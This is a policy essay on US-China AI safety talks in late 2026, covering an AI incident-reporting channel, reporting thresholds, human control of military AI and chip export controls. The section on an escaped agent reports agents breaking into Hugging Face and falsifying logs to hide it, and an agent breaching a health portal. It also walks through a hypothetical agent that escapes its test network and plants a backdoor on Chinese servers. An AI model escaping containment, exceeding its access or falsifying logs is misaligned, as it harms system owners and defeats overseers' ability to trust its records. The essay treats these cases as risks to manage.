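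The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua wrote "AI" throughout. Trump's order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning as "AI," so the difference should be harmless in most settings, but it may cause confusion in an incident channel. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, so a Chinese duty officer who took an American notice of an "SI incident" literally could imagine something much worse than an office agent that had accessed the wrong database.

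Neither account defines an incident, which is a more serious gap. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear how grave an event would have to be for the channel to be used, and what each side would have to tell the other.

### The meetings of November 2026

Bessent described his aims for the next round to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. In his prepared remarks, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." Such an exchange, if it happens, would bring the governments close to the shared test protocols that researchers have proposed, but the September accounts do not mention testing. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the governments should next discuss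 what developers must do before they release a system. That would be harder to agree on, because a government can describe its testing practice without requiring anything of its companies.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two presidents wanted people involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which sounded like a large extension of the Lima principle. He added in the same interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

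These rules are different. Picking out a truck and firing at it is a military decision, but few officers would call it a major operation, so the first rule would forbid a drone to do it alone and the second might not. It is also unclear whether Beijing accepts either wording. The understanding was not in any written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account that Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua. That is compatible with Bessent's account but much more general.

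TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries suggest another problem, since their two definitions of meaningful human control would permit different weapons. The Lima statement is narrower but more valuable because both governments put it in writing.

Experts had expected the next round of the AI dialogue around the time of the APEC summit. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin still described the round as due that month. As of 4 December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. The officials may have met quietly, or they may have postponed the round until Trump and Xi's next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the September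 session within about a week, so the silence is mild evidence of a delay.

### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel is useful only if the two governments find out about incidents. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, that each country would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Otherwise officials might learn of an accident from the press. A company whose AI agent has broken into a foreign server has good reason to keep quiet, because disclosure could lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

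A reporting duty may be politically difficult in the United States because it is a form of regulation, and Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. A duty in only one country would also make the exchange uneven, since only that country's government would have accidents to report.

The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices, and officials might take each one more seriously. But the notices would often come too late, because a warning helps a hospital most before its computers fail.

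I would favor an incident channel with two levels. Technical staff would exchange brief notices about any confirmed break-in and call senior officials only when serious harm has occurred or seems likely.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders. She distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel seems much better suited to accidents, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it, and one that has suffered an attack may not want to reveal how much it knows.

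The channel also needs people to read the messages. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions. They would need to be on duty at night, since Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, and to have the authority to send a first notice without waiting for a minister's approval.

Finally, the governments have to protect what they share, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on this. Officials on each side would want assurance that the other would not pass a description of a software flaw to its hackers. Each government could promise to use a notice only for repairs and not to publish it. It would be harder to promise that nobody would later cite it to support sanctions, since an American legislator or prosecutor might not feel bound by a Treasury official's assurance. China would have to decide in advance whether its data rules let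 staff send server records abroad in an emergency.

### A notice about an escaped agent

Incidents in 2026 made this kind of accident easy to imagine. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

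In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an agent that looks for software flaws. The agent is supposed to stay inside a closed network, but it gets out, uses a stolen password to enter the servers of a shipping company in Ningbo, China, and installs a small program that would let it return. Six hours later, an engineer notices and disconnects the agent.

The danger is not quite over, because the program is still on the servers in Ningbo and someone else could use it. The American company cannot remove it without breaking in again, so somebody in China has to. The company reports the incident to a U.S. agency, whose staff check the records and send a first notice to their Chinese counterparts. It could contain:

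- the time of the break-in and the network addresses of the servers the agent entered;
- what the agent did there, as far as the company knows;
- a hash of the program it installed, so that the shipping company can search for it;
- the time when the company disconnected the agent, and whether any copies might still be running;
- a statement that the agent escaped from a test and that no government agency directed it.

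The notice would not have to describe how the company trained the model or what else the agent can do. The stolen password is easy to deal with, since the shipping company can change it. If the agent had used an unknown flaw in common software, the Americans would face a harder choice. The Chinese side would need to know about the flaw to close it, but could also use it against everyone who had not yet installed a fix. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the software's maker at once and give the Chinese side a temporary workaround, such as turning off the affected feature.

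The break-in requires a notice under Triolo's trigger but might not under Chan's, since the ships are still sailing. But a notice would be valuable because the Chinese company can fix the problem cheaply before anyone suffers serious harm.

Chinese officials might not believe the last item, because an American intelligence service caught inside a Chinese server could also blame an escaped agent. To make its account easier to check, the U.S. agency could include a hash of the company's full activity log in the first notice. If the company later disclosed parts of the log, the Chinese side could compare them with its own records and confirm that nobody had rewritten the log since the notice. The hash would not prove that the log was accurate to begin with. After the Hugging Face break-in, American staff would also have to check whether the agent could have altered the log, and the company should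 keep a second copy where the agent cannot reach it.

The Americans may not know about the accident when the Chinese side discovers it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have spent that week without an explanation for an attack from American computers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A channel should therefore also carry questions, so that Chinese staff can send the addresses and times of an attack and ask whether an American company recognizes them.

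Questions would be especially important for open-weight models. If a user in a third country runs a Chinese model that breaks into an American bank, the developer has no record of the break-in and cannot report it. Chinese staff could still explain how the model usually behaves but could not stop it.

### When official channels go silent

The two governments already have channels for military accidents, but a political dispute can easily close them. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers from both countries discuss how to avoid collisions at sea and in the air. Those meetings stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. Chinese forces held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, so the meetings stopped when the risk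 of an accident was unusually high.

A direct line can fail too. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said it asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, and that Beijing declined. Taking the call might have looked like accepting the American version of events.

The U.S. and Chinese militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These meetings are weak evidence of how well the military channels would work in another crisis, because relations between the two presidents were warm at the time.

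Another weakness of the AI dialogue is that it belongs to the trade talks. This has advantages, because Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva probably did not. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the two governments started raising tariffs again, they might cancel the AI dialogue along with everything else on the schedule.

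The incident channel could keep running even when ministers were not meeting if staff on both sides exchanged test messages every week as part of their routine work. A government could still order them to stop, but that would take a deliberate decision, whereas a dialogue can lapse because a government fails to set a date, as seems to have happened with the Geneva talks.

### Chip controls and safety talks

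Chinese officials and state media argue that Washington cannot both restrict China's technology and ask for China's help with safety. A China Daily editorial called the two policies contradictory a week before the Shenzhen meeting. Four days later the U.S. Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips abroad, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Chinese ministries objected, and on 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman was still warning against a "technological iron curtain," according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

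Cai Cuihong of Fudan thinks that when either country seeks safety through a technological lead, it may make both less secure. A Chinese laboratory that expects Washington to act against any sign of progress has a reason to hide what its best model can do, including the dangerous abilities that a safety exchange needs to cover. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. Beijing can see this as a request to help protect the American lead.

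The U.S. government holds that the two subjects are separate. Bessent says that human control of military decisions has nothing to do with competition, and that a technological lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also insists that Washington wants to reduce risks, not decouple. A supporter of chip controls could add that both countries would suffer if an AI agent escaped, so China has its own reasons to cooperate and the United States need not offer chips in return.

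Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is less optimistic about what talks can achieve. He told a panel quoted by VOA that any cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of September may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on, though talks could still build some confidence.

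The record does not support the strongest Chinese claim. Beijing sent a delegation to Geneva in 2024 although Washington's broad chip controls were already in force, and Xi called for coordination on AI safety on the day the new rule took effect. The controls evidently do not stop the two governments from talking. They may still reduce what the talks achieve, since Chinese officials spent part of the Geneva meeting complaining about them. Proof that Beijing put off the November round because of the new rule would be much better evidence of harm, but none is public.

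The controls probably do more damage to technical work. Gulf News reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. This makes it harder for teams in the two countries to reproduce each other's results. The latest restrictions have also reportedly slowed some Chinese models, which American supporters of the restrictions would count as a success. China may restrict exports too, since Beijing has proposed controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack. If it defined those tools broadly, a Chinese researcher might need permission to share an agent built for safety tests.

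Making all safety talks wait for this dispute to end would be a mistake. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 is still the best chip China is allowed to buy, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Trump concedes that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell. Neither government seems likely to change course soon, and an agent could escape before either does. A notice about a break-in in Ningbo is worth sending regardless of which chip the agent was running on.

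### What researchers can supply

Bessent and He are economic officials, and neither could be expected to tell from a server log whether an AI agent acted by itself or on someone's orders. People who build and test agents can tell, and the governments would need their help at several points.

Researchers could help word the threshold for reporting an incident. If the governments agreed to report every "loss of control," they would soon disagree over what counts, because the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries define the term differently. Researchers could replace it with events that both sides can observe, such as an AI system entering a computer without the owner's permission. They could also draft and publish the form for the first notice.

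Researchers could test the channel before anyone needs it. Xiao suggests joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks. Teams in Beijing and Washington might work through the Ningbo case with invented server records. One team would write the notice, and the other would use it to find the program. They could record how long the search took, which details were missing, and whether the second team believed the break-in was an accident. The results would be useful to officials even if the government dialogue had stalled.

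Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic short-term goal for the governments is to discuss how each sees the risks of advanced AI. Researchers can make that discussion more concrete by bringing test results that both sides can reproduce. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practices depends on this, because officials learn little from each other's assurances that their countries test models carefully.

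But researchers cannot force a company to report an accident, and a professor who receives an urgent message has no authority to order a shipping company to search its servers. Institutions with official standing, such as the American testing center and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, have to staff the channel. Each government could start by naming an office and a telephone number.
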